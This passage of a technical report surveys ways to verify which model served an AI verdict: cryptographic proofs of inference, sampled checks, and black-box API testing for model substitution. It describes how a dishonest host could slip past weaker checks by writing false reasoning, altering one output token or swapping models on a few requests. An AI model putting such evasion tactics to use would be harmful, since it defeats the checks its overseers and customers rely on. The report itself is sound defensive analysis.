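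The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which is another reason to test and pin that version. Proofs also leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. The leak is harmless if S is open-weight, but a provider would not want to hand out 12,000 proofs for a closed model.

Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default it checks a single token that follows a window of 1,024 tokens. That window is too short for most reports and the accounts behind them. Checking one token is enough if S answers "pass" or "fail" immediately. If S reasons first, the host could write false reasoning that leads to the verdict it wants, and a proof of the last token wouldn't reveal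 this. An optional setting checks every token, though by a looser standard.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* page quotes a public commitment by Anthropic to develop a "prototype of provable inference" that ties outputs to specific weights. Companies that pin a closed S, such as Claude, currently have to take the provider's word for which weights produced a verdict, and proofs about Llama don't change that. They would no longer have to if the provider offered such proofs for its commercial models.

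### Cheaper checks that cover less

Several systems avoid most of the extra computation by checking only part of the calculation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds less than 1% to the time a 13-billion-weight model takes to answer, but it does not prove the full inference correct. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to a record of its calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals selected parts for checking. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove inference on the same model. The faster method depends on an assumption about how the calculations of different models differ, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

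Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the original model's calculation, so the provider doesn't have to convert it to whole numbers. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work it committed to, or replace just under half of the tokens in an answer, and still pass. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

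These limits make sense against a host that wants to save money, because it has to skip a lot of work to save much. They work poorly against a host with a stake in the verdict, because it can run S honestly and then change one word at the end to turn a "fail" into a "pass". Song excludes small changes to the output from the system's guarantee, so the two companies would need a full proof of the verdict, or a rerun, to detect such a change.

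### Testing an API from outside

If S is closed and its provider offers neither attestation nor proofs, the companies can only test its answers. A customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one such method, model equality testing. With about ten answers per prompt, its median success rate at detecting a range of changes was 77.4%. At 5 cents a call, a monthly test with ten answers to each of 50 prompts would cost $25, as much as the month's verdicts cost.

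The trusted copy is hard to get. For a closed model, the companies can compare the service only with its own earlier answers, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it was running S to begin with. If they buy access through a reseller, they can also compare the reseller's answers with those from the provider's official API. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where models tend to give different answers. It caught all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarm in 16 tests of honest services.

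Sixteen tests are too few to rule out false alarms. Even if 17% of honest services failed, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 16 tests. Repeated testing also raises the risk, since an honest host with a 5% chance of failing each monthly test has a 71% chance of failing at least once in two years. The companies should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

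An honest service can also look suspicious because of its settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or sampling setting can change the answers enough to suggest a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) deliberately ignores changes in temperature and reasoning effort because a reseller makes no extra profit from them. The report contract fixes both settings because either could change a verdict, so the companies would want a test that detects changes to them.

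*API-TAIL* (2026) describes occasional substitution of another model as the difficult case to detect and the one that matters economically, because the host saves money while most answers stay genuine. If a host diverts 2% of requests at random, only about ten of 500 test answers will come from the other model. Even a perfect result would cover only the test prompts, so if the supplier disputes the verdict on report 7,000, the test can't show which model produced that verdict.
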